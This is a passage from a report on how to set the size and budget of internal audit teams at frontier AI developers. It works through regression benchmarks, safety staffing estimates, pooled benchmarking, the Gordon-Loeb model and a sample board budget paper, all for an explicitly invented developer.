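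Both models have limited fit. Eulerich and Lohmann's linear model has an adjusted R² of 0.29, so it leaves about 70% of the differences in team size unexplained. A more flexible version, which lets the effect of each characteristic vary with that characteristic's value, reaches 0.37. In that version, the effect of additional employees on the number of auditors shrinks as companies grow and disappears at about 10,000 employees. Goodwin-Stewart and Kent's model reached 0.51, but only after they dropped variables that added little and counted the four teams with more than 25 auditors as having 25.

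The studies also differ on the effect of the board. Carcello and colleagues found larger budgets where the audit committee reviewed the budget, and Anderson and colleagues found larger teams where the committee was stronger. Eulerich and Lohmann found smaller teams where the committee or the supervisory board signed the audit plan. They suggest that boards were restraining heads of audit who wanted to expand their teams for their own benefit. This is possible, but their data can't show whether the smaller teams were more efficient or too small.

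The main weakness of treating regression results as advice is that the model predicts how many auditors a similar company would have, which is the ideal number only if similar companies have already found theirs. In *Choosing the Ideal Internal Audit Function Size* (2013), Karla Zehms, who worked on the 2012 study, describes that study's model as a way to find a company's ideal team size. The Institute of Internal Auditors sold an online tool based on the model, which recommended a number of auditors from details the company entered. Zehms argues that a decade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the field had reached an equilibrium that allowed researchers to study best practice. But companies can settle on similar team sizes because they face the same law or copy each other.

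### Applying the figures to the invented developer

The results for the invented developer differ greatly. The revenue figure is based on a cost of $600,000 a year per auditor, the same invented cost used earlier for a specialist.

| Benchmark | Source of the ratio | Team for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average team at organisations with up to 5,000 employees | Internal Audit Foundation | 7.7 |
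| 2.4 auditors per 1,000 employees | Eulerich and Lohmann | 7.2 |
| Linear regression, as a non-financial company | Eulerich and Lohmann | 4.5 |
| Linear regression, as a financial company | Eulerich and Lohmann | 11.4 |
| Budget of up to 0.5% of revenue | Chartered IIA | Up to 167 |

The ratio of 2.4 auditors per 1,000 employees comes from dividing the sample's average team of 8.1 auditors by its average workforce of 3,401. The regression results are based on the assumptions that the developer has 30 auditable units, isn't listed on a stock exchange, and has an audit committee that neither signs the audit plan nor meets the head of audit privately. The developer is otherwise assumed to resemble the average company in the sample.

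The regression is more detailed than a simple ratio but imprecise. Its typical error is about nine auditors, twice its estimate of 4.5 for a non-financial company. Some of that error comes from a few very large teams, as the largest team in the sample had 110 people and the median team had five.

The ratio per employee gives about seven auditors, while the ratio to revenue allows up to 167. At $600,000 each, seven auditors cost $4.2 million a year, which is about 0.02% of the invented developer's $20 billion in revenue and within the UK range of 0.5% or less. The board therefore couldn't use the ratio to revenue to judge whether seven, 12 or 100 auditors would be normal.

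The gap exists because the invented developer has unusually high revenue for its size, about $6.7 million per employee. A company with the same 3,000 employees but $300,000 in revenue per employee would have $900 million in revenue. At 0.5%, it could spend $4.5 million on auditing, enough for seven or eight auditors, and the two ratios would nearly agree. The developer has 22 times that revenue, so under the revenue ratio it would have 22 times as many auditors to check the same number of people.

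#### Revenue that grows faster than a team can

Revenue is an especially poor base for setting the audit budget of a company whose sales are growing quickly. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. A budget fixed at 0.5% of run rate would have grown from $45 million to at least $235 million in about five months. At $600,000 per auditor, the team would have had to grow from 75 people to about 390.

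No company could find and train that many auditors in five months, and there is little reason to think it should. More sales do increase some risks, because more people use the models and may misuse them. But a review of who can approve a release takes about as long when revenue is $47 billion as when it is $9 billion. Price changes also affect revenue without making the models safer or more dangerous.

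A ratio of auditors to revenue can also understate how many auditors a developer needs. A developer that has a powerful model but hasn't released it may have almost no revenue, so the ratio would imply almost no auditors. Yet staff may already be using the model, and its weights may already be worth stealing.

The Australian results suggest that a fixed ratio is also the wrong form. In Goodwin-Stewart and Kent's model, the number of auditors rises with the logarithm of assets, so each doubling adds about one auditor, however large the company already is. If revenue worked the same way, growth from $9 billion to $47 billion would add between two and three auditors. The model is based on much smaller companies, so this isn't a recommendation for Anthropic. But it shows how much the result of multiplying a ratio by revenue depends on the unstated assumption that staffing grows in proportion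 to revenue.

### What is known about AI developers

Figures from AI developers themselves would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide them to a Bloomberg columnist. The columnist then asked the London firm Glass.ai to investigate how many people at the four companies work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. According to the column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai's March 2026 estimate was 373 people, or at most 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

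Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for staff who do safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws.

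The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may miss people who have no public profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety, and the columnist acknowledges that it probably leaves out some relevant staff. But bug bounty participants are often outsiders, and counting them as safety staff but not as employees would make the percentage too high.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but again declined to give their own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many of its staff work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described its own as extensive.

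Anthropic's objection is a reasonable criticism of the count. An engineer who builds safeguards on a product team does safety work, whatever her title. But outsiders can't tell how large the error is without the companies' own numbers.

The estimate doesn't measure how many internal auditors these companies have. It counts people who build safeguards together with people who check them, and it might miss an internal auditor with a conventional title. Two developers could have the same count even if one employed 20 auditors and the other none. At 3.4%, the invented developer would have about 102 safety staff. It has 300 if it counts all its safety staff, which is far above the estimate, but 60 if it counts only those in safety assurance, which is well below it.

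### How developers could pool their figures

Developers could produce better figures by reporting them to a shared exchange. Such exchanges are common in internal audit. For example, the IIA's *Internal Audit Is an Affordable, High-Value Investor Protection* draws on the institute's Internal Audit Benchmark Hub. An exchange for AI developers would first need shared definitions, and it should collect more than headcounts.

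| What each developer reports | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Full-time equivalents in the third line, with employees and contractors listed separately | Comparing team sizes |
| Other independent checkers | Full-time equivalents who check safety work that they didn't do themselves | Estimating how much the auditors can rely on others |
| Audit days | Days logged for each finished audit of a model, system or governance process | Correcting time estimates |
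| Coverage | Share of high-risk units audited in the past year | Telling a lean team from an incomplete plan |
| Sufficiency | Whether the head of audit considers the resources adequate | Telling whether the average comes from adequate teams |

The audit days would probably be the most valuable item, because the invented developer has not tested its assumption that a high-risk audit takes 100 days. If five developers reported that auditing a safety classifier took them between 140 and 180 days, the invented developer could correct its plan immediately. These figures would also become outdated more slowly than headcounts at fast-growing companies.

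A developer can raise its coverage score by listing fewer units as high risk. The exchange could reduce this problem by naming a few units that every developer has, such as access to model weights, and asking developers when each was last audited.

#### Who collects the figures

Developers are unlikely to send budget and staffing figures directly to competitors, so a neutral party has to collect them. The Frontier Model Forum knows the industry, but its members are the companies that would be reporting. The EU's AI Office could demand accurate answers, but developers would worry that it might use them in an investigation. The Institute of Internal Auditors has the most experience with this kind of survey, but it represents auditors and has an interest in larger teams. An independent university group or survey firm may be the most widely acceptable choice, provided it has someone who understands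 the difference between evaluators and auditors.

The collector would also need to check some of the answers, because developers who know that others will see the results have a reason to describe evaluators or compliance staff as internal auditors. The collector could ask for an organisation chart and confirm that the people counted report to the head of audit.

#### Confidentiality in a very small group

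Existing surveys keep companies' answers confidential partly by including many companies. Eulerich and Lohmann received their data from national institutes of internal auditors on condition of anonymity and confidentiality, and their sample of 283 companies is too large for anyone to work out one company's answer from an average. The Internal Audit Foundation analyses an industry separately only if at least 30 responses come from it, and there are far fewer than 30 frontier developers.

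Suppose four developers have 4, 6, 10 and 20 auditors, and the collector publishes only the average, which is 10. If the developer with four auditors drops out the next year and the others don't change, the average rises to 12. Anyone can multiply each year's average by that year's number of participants and find that the total fell from 40 to 36, which reveals that the developer that left had four auditors.

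The collector could publish broad ranges instead of averages and withhold any result that would identify a participant. It could also include companies outside the group that do some of the same audits, such as cloud providers with strict access controls. A larger group would protect participants better, but its members would be less alike. Cloud providers' figures would help with audits of access controls but would be of little help with audits of dangerous-capability tests.

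#### Competition law

Competition authorities can object when competitors exchange sensitive information, such as pay, costs or future plans. A developer that reported both its audit budget and its number of auditors would reveal roughly what it pays them, which is sensitive because auditors who understand AI are scarce. Developers should therefore share past staffing and audit days instead of salaries and hiring plans.

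Guidance issued in 1996 by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission illustrates the usual precautions. The agencies said they wouldn't normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25% of the figure. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers protection, but it is still a useful starting point for designing a survey.

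The example with four developers would fail two of these conditions, because it has fewer than five participants and one developer employs half the auditors. Developers would need legal advice in each country before they exchange anything. They should also keep the exchange separate from any discussion of how many auditors they ought to have. An agreement among competitors to limit spending on auditors would be much harder to defend than a report of what they spent last year.

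### Why a true average may still be too low

Even if developers exchanged complete and accurate figures on budgets and staffing, the figures would show only what developers currently do. If every developer had too few auditors, the average would be too low for all of them.

This may have happened before. *Changes in Internal Auditing During the Time of the Major US Accounting Scandals* (Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan, 2005) examined 271 mid-sized US public companies around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Internal audit budgets and staffing rose markedly, with some evidence of larger budget increases at smaller companies. The increases don't prove that the earlier teams were too small, because lawmakers and the media were also paying much more attention to internal controls. But a company that had matched its peers just before the scandals would have copied budgets and staffing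 levels that many of those peers soon decided to raise.

Comparisons between frontier developers can also mislead because the companies can share blind spots. For example, the isolation of test environments failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If neither company had planned an audit of that isolation, comparing their audit plans that spring would have reassured both.

Incentives can also keep audit teams small at every company. A developer pays the full cost of its auditors, but if one of its models contributes to a catastrophe, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend less on checking than the public would want. A developer that spends much more than its competitors also takes on costs and delays that they avoid, so it may hesitate to be the first to expand its team.

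Using the average as a target can make this worse. The four developers with 4, 6, 10 and 20 auditors have an average of 10. If the developer with 20 cuts its team to 10 and the others stay the same, the average falls to 7.5. If the developers above the new average cut their teams to match it the next year, it falls to about 6.3. The average keeps moving towards the smallest team, even though nobody has found that fewer auditors are enough. If the developers below the average hired up to it instead, the average would rise towards the largest team, again without evidence that the largest team is the right size.

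An average can also be too high. Heads of audit have an interest in larger teams, so some of the 30% who told the Internal Audit Foundation that their funding was insufficient may have wanted more than they needed. Auditors may also repeat work that others have done.

A benchmark is therefore most useful for raising questions. If a developer has far fewer auditors than its peers, its board should ask what the peers audit that it doesn't. If it has far more, the head of audit should be able to name the audits that account for the difference. The invented developer's head of audit can do that. If the board cut her team from 13 people, including her and the contractors, to the survey average of 7.7, the 6.7 auditors besides her could provide about 918 audit days a year. Auditing the 10 high-risk units once takes 1,000 days, so the team couldn't complete those audits even if it did nothing else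 in the plan.

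## Setting a size without a reliable risk map or peer figures

If a developer has no risk map it trusts and no peer figures worth copying, its head of audit still has to put a number in the budget. To choose that number, the developer can count the work that can't be postponed, borrow a rule from another dangerous industry, reserve a fixed share of some budget, or spend until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

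### A minimum team from unavoidable work

Some audit work doesn't depend on a risk rating, because a law or the board requires it or an event makes it necessary. The head of audit lists this work, estimates how many days per year each item takes, and divides the total by the days one auditor has available in a year to get the number of auditors needed for it.

*Internal Audit Staffing* (Nellegar and Abbott, 2006) describes the conversion for New York State agencies, where the rules called for a procurement audit at least every three years. If the audit takes 40 days at each of an agency's 12 locations, the agency needs 40 × 12 ÷ 3 = 160 days a year. The same calculation works for an AI developer with several sites. In the table, the figure of three releases a year is based on the earlier estimate of a major release about every 110 days, and the other figures are invented.

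| Unavoidable work at the invented developer | Calculation | Days per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Evidence and access for the outside audit that the law requires | 1 × 60 | 60 |
| Access controls at four sites, every two years | 40 × 4 ÷ 2 | 80 |
| Checks before major releases | 3 × 40 | 120 |
| Incident reviews | 2 × 70 | 140 |
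| Follow-up of earlier findings | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **540** |

The earlier figure of 137 audit days per auditor excludes the fifth of each auditor's time reserved for follow-up and urgent requests. This table lists that work separately, so the divisor should be 171 days, which gives a total of 3.2 auditors.

The team also needs cover for absence, and how much it needs depends on which skills the work requires. Suppose AI specialists do the release checks and half of the incident reviews. That work takes 190 days, only slightly more than one person can supply. But if the developer had one specialist and she was ill, a release would have to wait or go ahead unchecked, so it needs two. The other 350 days of work require just over two generalists, and a third gives the team some slack. The minimum is therefore five auditors and a head of audit.

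Smaller teams are a poor model. Eight of the 35 New York agencies that answered a survey had one person assigned to internal audit, and two of those eight people spent less than half their time on it. The working group behind the report considered one-person units less than ideal because auditing relies on an exchange of ideas. The IIA's *Small Audit Functions, Large Audit Abilities* cites a 2024 survey in which 17% of audit teams had one to three full-time employees and 35% had four to nine. Very small teams are the most likely to lack a skill they need, yet only 32% of the smallest teams used outside firms, compared with 60% of all teams. A developer that starts with the minimum should budget for contractors from the beginning.

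Incident reviews are the hardest item to estimate. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power alone to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. At $600,000 per auditor, the same money would pay for seven to 25 auditors for a year. An audit team wouldn't have to repeat the company's whole investigation, but rerunning part of it would require money for computing as well as auditors' time.

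This rule's main weakness is that it measures what others demand of the auditors, which may have little to do with danger. Among the New York agencies that could list their recurring audits with time estimates, totals ranged from 13.5 to 3,722 days a year. A developer with few legal duties would get a tiny team however dangerous its models were. The listed work also does little to find faults that nobody suspects. After the listed work, five auditors would have 315 days left to look for such faults, enough to audit about three of the invented developer's 10 high-risk units.

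### Rules from nuclear power, aviation and banking

Other dangerous industries have had decades to set rules on who must be present and who may check whose work. A developer that wants to borrow one of these rules has to find out what the rule protects against and what the required number of people scales with. The developer can then keep the parts that apply to its own work.

| Source of the rule | Requirement | What it scales with |
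|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operating crews | At a site with one reactor, two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on each shift while it runs; one of each while it is shut down | Whether the reactor is running |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quality assurance | Auditors have no direct responsibility for the area they audit | No number |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, cabin crew | On airliners with more than 100 seats, two flight attendants plus one for every further 50 seats or part of 50 | Seats |
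| US Federal Aviation Administration, maintenance | Nobody performs a required inspection of their own work | No number |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, *The internal audit function in banks* (2012) | Internal audit is independent of the activities it audits | No number |

The numerical rules are for staffing operations. For example, a site with four posts that must be filled day and night needs 35,040 hours of work a year. If each operator works 1,760 hours a year after leave and training, the site needs about 20 operators. A developer could use this calculation for staff who watch a training run around the clock, but those staff belong to the first or second line, so the calculation doesn't help determine how many auditors the company needs.

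The cabin crew ratio doesn't transfer to AI developers either. It works because the number of seats is a good measure of how many people the crew may have to evacuate. Nothing at an AI developer is as directly related to an auditor's work, and the earlier comparisons by employees and revenue gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20.

Independence rules from other fields carry over well to AI developers. An aviation mechanic may not inspect her own repair, and for the same reason an evaluator shouldn't decide whether her own capability tests are adequate. Under the audit profession's standards, internal auditors should not assess activities they were responsible for during the previous 12 months. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for the outside assessors it has let into the company.

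Independence rules affect the size of the team indirectly. If the invented developer recruits an audit specialist from among its 40 evaluators, then for a year she can't audit the tests she worked on, and somebody else with the same skills has to. This is a second reason to employ at least two specialists. But independence rules that don't set a minimum number of staff can still leave a team very small. New York's law required certain agencies to appoint a director of internal audit but didn't require the director to have any staff, which helps explain the one-person units.

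A reactor needs a larger crew when it is running, and AI developers could also adjust staffing to what their models are doing. The invented developer could require two auditors for every major model that is in large-scale training or awaiting release. If it usually has two such models, it has to fill four posts on each of 260 weekdays. At 171 days per auditor, that takes about six auditors.

The number two in that rule is a guess. AI developers can't base their requirements on a well-defined danger, as nuclear regulators can. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that risk assessment for reactors concentrates on core damage that would release radioactivity. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer. For AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, he found no past incidents to study and no statistics from which to estimate a frequency.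 A board may trust a ratio because it resembles one from nuclear power, even though the evidence for the nuclear ratio doesn't support using a similar one for AI.

### A fixed share of a budget

The simplest rule seems to be to give the team a fixed percentage of some base, such as the developer's research budget or computing power. The developer also has to decide what counts towards that share, over what period, and who checks the result. OpenAI's experience illustrates the risk of leaving these details open.

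In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

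In May 2024 both leaders of the team left, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI said the work would continue in its research unit, according to a Bloomberg report in The Irish Times. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The New Yorker found that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

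OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, it said the promise covered safety work across the company, not just one team. On that reading, the team's small share doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but OpenAI hasn't published a company-wide total to show that it kept it.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The 20% applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The table shows what the team would receive under two of these readings if the company's computing power doubled every year, which is an invented growth rate.

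| Year | Total computing power | Share if the promise means 20% of the original amount each year | Share if it means 5% of the original amount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A company could keep either version of the promise and still devote less than 3% of its computing power to the work by the fourth year. Its managers and safety researchers could also disagree in good faith about whether it had kept the promise.

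The best-known proposal for a fixed share of the budget comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They want spending on safety to be comparable with spending on making AI more capable.

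Neither the pledge nor the proposal can be used to set an audit headcount, because both would pay for research on making AI systems safe, not for checks on a company's existing measures. If the invented developer spent $9 billion a year on AI research (also an invented figure), a third of that would be $3 billion, which would pay for 5,000 auditors at $600,000 each in a company with 3,000 employees.

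A developer could set the team's size as a percentage of a smaller base, such as the number of safety staff. The invented developer has 300 safety staff, so 2% gives six auditors, 5% gives 15 and 10% gives 30. No published evidence favours any of these percentages. A fixed share protects a team from having to bargain for its resources every quarter, as Superalignment had to. But the team's size depends heavily on the percentage, and people can easily forget that somebody simply chose it.

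Another 20% figure, with a different meaning, appeared in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI first decided what to monitor and then worked out how much compute that required. This is sounder than starting with a percentage, and it makes the figure easier to check because compute is recorded separately for each monitored training run. However, the figure measures only compute and doesn't indicate how many people should check the monitoring.

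### Spending until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss

Economists would usually object to all three rules because none of them accounts for what the spending achieves. In principle, a company should keep adding auditors as long as each new one prevents more in losses than they cost to employ. The best-known version of this idea for security budgets is the Gordon-Loeb model, developed by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland.

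#### How the model works

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the model for practitioners. It begins with a set of information that attackers might breach. The chance of a breach under current conditions is *v*, and the loss if it happens is *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. The company spends an additional amount *z* on security, which lowers the chance from *v* to *s(z, v)*. The net benefit is the expected loss avoided minus the cost:

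(*v* − *s(z, v)*) × *L* − *z*

The model assumes three things about *s*: spending lowers the chance of a breach, each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and enough spending can bring it arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero. Spending is optimal when the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of *s*, the optimal amount never exceeds *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718, or roughly 37% of the expected loss.

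A simple case shows where *e* comes from. Suppose every extra dollar reduces the remaining chance by the same proportion, so that *s* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works. The next dollar then prevents *kvL* × *e*^(−*kz*) dollars of expected loss. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best spending level, *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, that spending is ln(*x*)/*x*, with *x* = *kvL*. The share reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

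If the invented developer faces a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in a year, its expected loss is $100 million and the ceiling is $36.8 million. That would pay for about 74 posts at $500,000 each, or about 61 at the $600,000 used elsewhere for an auditor.

#### Why 74 is a ceiling

The best amount to spend depends on how effective the spending is, and it reaches the ceiling at only one level of effectiveness. The table uses the formula above and measures effectiveness by the cost of halving the chance of the loss.

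| Cost of halving the chance (invented) | Best amount to spend | Posts at $500,000 | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $6.1 million | 12 | 0.1% |
| $5 million | $19.0 million | 38 | 0.7% |
| $25.5 million | $36.8 million | 74 | 3.7% |
| $50 million | $23.6 million | 47 | 7.2% |
| $70 million | Nothing | 0 | 10% |

A board that hired 74 people because the ceiling allowed it would have overspent in every row except the middle one. If protection is cheap, a small amount of spending prevents nearly all the loss worth preventing, and if it is very expensive, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss.

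The money also has to cover everything else that reduces the risk, including better safeguards and the engineers who build them. A tenth of the $36.8 million would pay for seven auditing posts. An audit prevents a loss only when somebody fixes what the auditors find, so an auditor's benefit depends partly on colleagues elsewhere in the company.

The model also implies, contrary to ordinary audit planning, that a larger expected loss does not always justify more spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a fictitious manufacturer that adds security spending in steps of $1 million. To protect a set of data worth $100 million, the company spends $4 million if the chance of a breach is 20% but less than $4 million if it is 80%, although the expected loss is four times as high. The first few million dollars remove so much of the larger risk that another million would achieve little.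 Similarly, a developer may learn more by auditing a control that might work than by auditing one that everybody knows is broken. Money spent auditing the broken control would be better spent repairing it.

#### Guessed inputs

Nobody knows the chance or the cost of a catastrophe at an AI developer. If the yearly chance of a $5 billion theft of model weights is between 0.1% and 10%, the range used earlier, the spending ceiling for that risk alone is between $1.8 million and $184 million, or about four to 368 posts.

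The paper acknowledges that these estimates are imprecise but argues that making them systematically is better than deciding ad hoc. That defence is fair for a company that is attacked often and can compare its estimates with the results. Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a new paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou that keeps the 37% guideline. It advises companies to update the inputs as threats change, and its list of eight persistent problems includes extreme uncertainty about probabilities and the difficulty of valuing catastrophic losses. For a catastrophe that may never have happened, a company could have no new evidence for updating its estimates from one budget to the next.

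Mathematicians have shown that the ceiling also holds for many other forms of *s*, but other researchers have found cases where it fails. For example, suppose a company faces an expected loss of $100 million, and a control does nothing until the company has spent $60 million on it, then removes almost all the risk. Spending the $60 million is worthwhile, though it is far more than 37% of the expected loss. Isolating a test environment may be somewhat like this, since isolating it from nine out of ten networks leaves a model free to use the tenth.

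The result also changes when attackers adapt, as a state trying to steal model weights would. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much to invest. It finds that the defender's best spending is generally substantially higher than the Gordon-Loeb model predicts, and can jump suddenly as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

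#### Harm to people outside the company

The most serious problem for an AI developer is that the original model counts only the company's own losses. If a 10% risk would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the expected loss to society as a whole is $1 billion. Counting everyone's losses raises the ceiling from $36.8 million to $368 million, or from about 74 posts to about 736. A board that considers only its own company would therefore stop at a tenth of what could be justified for society.

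A later version of the model corrects this by adding the two losses together. *Investing in Cybersecurity* concludes that companies need additional incentives to spend the larger amount, since the benefits go to others. Even the corrected version requires a dollar value for deaths or for the loss of control over a dangerous system. The company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so in the original calculation the loss stops rising once a catastrophe is bad enough to wipe out that value.

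A developer can therefore use the model to show that a proposed team is worth its cost even from a selfish point of view. If the model shows that a larger team isn't worth it, the developer can infer little from that about what the public would want.

### Combining the rules

For the invented developer, the four rules give results from 0 to 74 auditors, and averaging them would be meaningless. The minimum team is the only result based on work the company can list, so it should be the floor. The head of audit can then build a range above it.

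She can name some areas where a failure would be serious even without a reliable risk map. At the invented developer, she picks six: tests for dangerous capabilities, the safety classifier, monitoring after release, incident response, release decisions and the test environments. She assumes 100 days for each, then recalculates in case all the work takes 50% longer. These figures are also invented.

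| | Unavoidable work | Six serious areas | Total days | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 540 | 0 | 540 | 5, including cover |
| Middle | 540 | 600 | 1,140 | 7 |
| Top | 810 | 900 | 1,710 | 10 |

The range is below the risk map's estimate of 12 to 20 auditors because it covers the unavoidable work plus only six of the 30 areas. A developer that partly trusts its map should extend the range upwards to include that estimate.

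A reasonable starting size is seven permanent auditors plus a reserve of 500 contractor days, which would cost $1.5 million at $3,000 a day. Together they almost reach the top of the range without committing the company to 10 permanent posts before it knows how long audits take. At three-quarters of normal output, seven new auditors supply about 900 days in the first year, 240 short of the middle estimate, so the reserve will be useful from the start. Starting with 10 permanent auditors makes more sense if suitable contractors are unavailable or if recruitment takes so long that the company couldn't make up a shortage in time.

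The starting size will probably be wrong, so the board should decide at the outset when to revise it and what would change it. Karnofsky recommends that companies approach AI risk management in this way, adopting early versions of their practices and revising them often, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. He is writing about safety frameworks, but the argument also applies to a staffing estimate. A company could use the promise of later revision as a reason to leave a small team as it is, but this is harder if the board has agreed in advance on the review dates and the findings that would change the team's size.

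| Date or finding | What the invented developer does |
|---|---|
| Three audits finished, or six months after the start | Replaces the assumed days with the logged ones and recalculates the range |
| Serious faults in two of the six areas | Adds two auditors and pays for discovery work |
| Urgent reviews use up the contractor reserve within nine months | Adds a permanent post for every 171 days of work beyond the plan |
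| A model crosses a capability threshold, or a new law requires an audit | Adds the extra days to the floor before the release or the legal deadline |
| Twelve months after the start, and every year after that | Reviews the floor, the range and the list of serious areas |

The thresholds in the table are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. Any thresholds should make it easier to enlarge the team than to shrink it, since a clean record is weak evidence that a smaller team would be enough. Before cutting posts, the board could ask outsiders to re-examine a few areas that the team had passed.

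Hiring auditors takes months, and a risk can grow faster than that. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models so that its monitoring, alignment and security could meet its standards. A developer can similarly agree to delay a release until its auditors finish the required check. This gives managers who want to release the model a reason to support hiring more auditors.

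## Getting the budget approved and checking that the team is large enough

Once the head of audit has settled on a team size, she proposes a plan and a budget to the board, which decides on both. Under Standard 8.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), she must assess whether the team has enough resources to fulfil its mandate and complete its plan. If it doesn't, she must develop a strategy for getting more, and tell the board what effect the shortfall has and how she will deal with it. Standard 10.1 requires her to seek the board's approval for the budget, and to report the effect of any lack of money promptly to the board and senior management.

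The board's own duties are weaker, because the Institute lists them as "essential conditions" rather than requirements. They include working with senior management to provide sufficient resources, and discussing at least once a year whether the team has enough people with the right skills. A head of audit can therefore comply with the standards while her team stays too small, as long as she has told the board that it is. The Institute of Internal Auditors–Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2023) says that charters typically require the audit committee to advise periodically on whether audit resources are adequate.

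Executives usually see the plan before the board does. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' planning guide, the head of audit discusses a draft with senior managers and revises it before presenting it to the directors. This catches mistakes, such as a planned audit of a system the company is about to replace. But it also lets executives talk her out of an audit before any director knows she wanted it. She can guard against this by giving the board a list of every audit she dropped during these discussions, with the reason. Standard 9.4 already requires her to explain why the plan leaves out an audit of a high-risk area.

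### A one-page budget paper

A director who doesn't know how long an audit takes will struggle to evaluate a request for 12 auditors. The Institute recommends that the plan also name the next audits the team would do with more money, so the board can judge whether the resources are adequate. The budget paper below does this for the invented developer.

All its figures are invented or calculated from invented ones. It assumes that each auditor provides 137 audit days a year and costs $600,000 a year. The team sizes exclude the head of audit and count contractors as full-time equivalents.

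| | 8 auditors | 12 auditors | 20 auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $4.8 million | $7.2 million | $12 million |
| Audit days per year | 1,096 | 1,644 | 2,740 |
| Audits in a normal year | 10 high-risk units and one moderate-risk unit | 10 high-risk, six moderate-risk and two or three low-risk units | The same as with 12, plus 11 repeat audits of the four units that change fastest |
| Left unaudited in a normal year | Five of the six moderate-risk units due, all low-risk units due, and all 12 repeat audits | All 12 repeat audits | One repeat audit |
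| Left unaudited in the first year, with new auditors at three-quarters output | Two high-risk units and all 20 others | Ten moderate-risk and eight low-risk units | Six low-risk units |
| What more money would buy next | The five missing moderate-risk audits | Repeat audits of model-level units | Searches for risks missing from the map |
| **Recommendation** | | **Approve, and review after six months** | |

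A finance chief may prefer eight auditors, which is close to the survey average for organisations of this size and enough to cover every high-risk unit in a normal year. The paper shows that a team of eight would complete only one moderate-risk audit a year, so the last of the 12 moderate-risk units would wait 12 years. Two high-risk units would also go without an audit in the first year. The board could have those two audited by using about 180 contractor days, at a cost of roughly $540,000 at $3,000 a day.

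Approving 20 auditors isn't necessarily the safest choice either. Eleven full repeat audits a year would exceed the 5% limit on the evaluators' time, and with shorter repeats about 15 auditors would be enough. The better argument for 20 is that the risk map may include only half of the high-risk units, and a head of audit who believes this should say so in the paper. If she doesn't trust the map at all, she should instead propose starting with seven permanent auditors and a reserve of 500 contractor days.

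Whichever option the board chooses, the minutes should record what it decided to leave unaudited. If an area later fails, anyone reading the minutes can then tell whether the auditors missed the fault or the board chose not to have the area audited. Directors may dislike this record, but it gives them a reason to read the paper carefully.

### Why managers shouldn't control the budget

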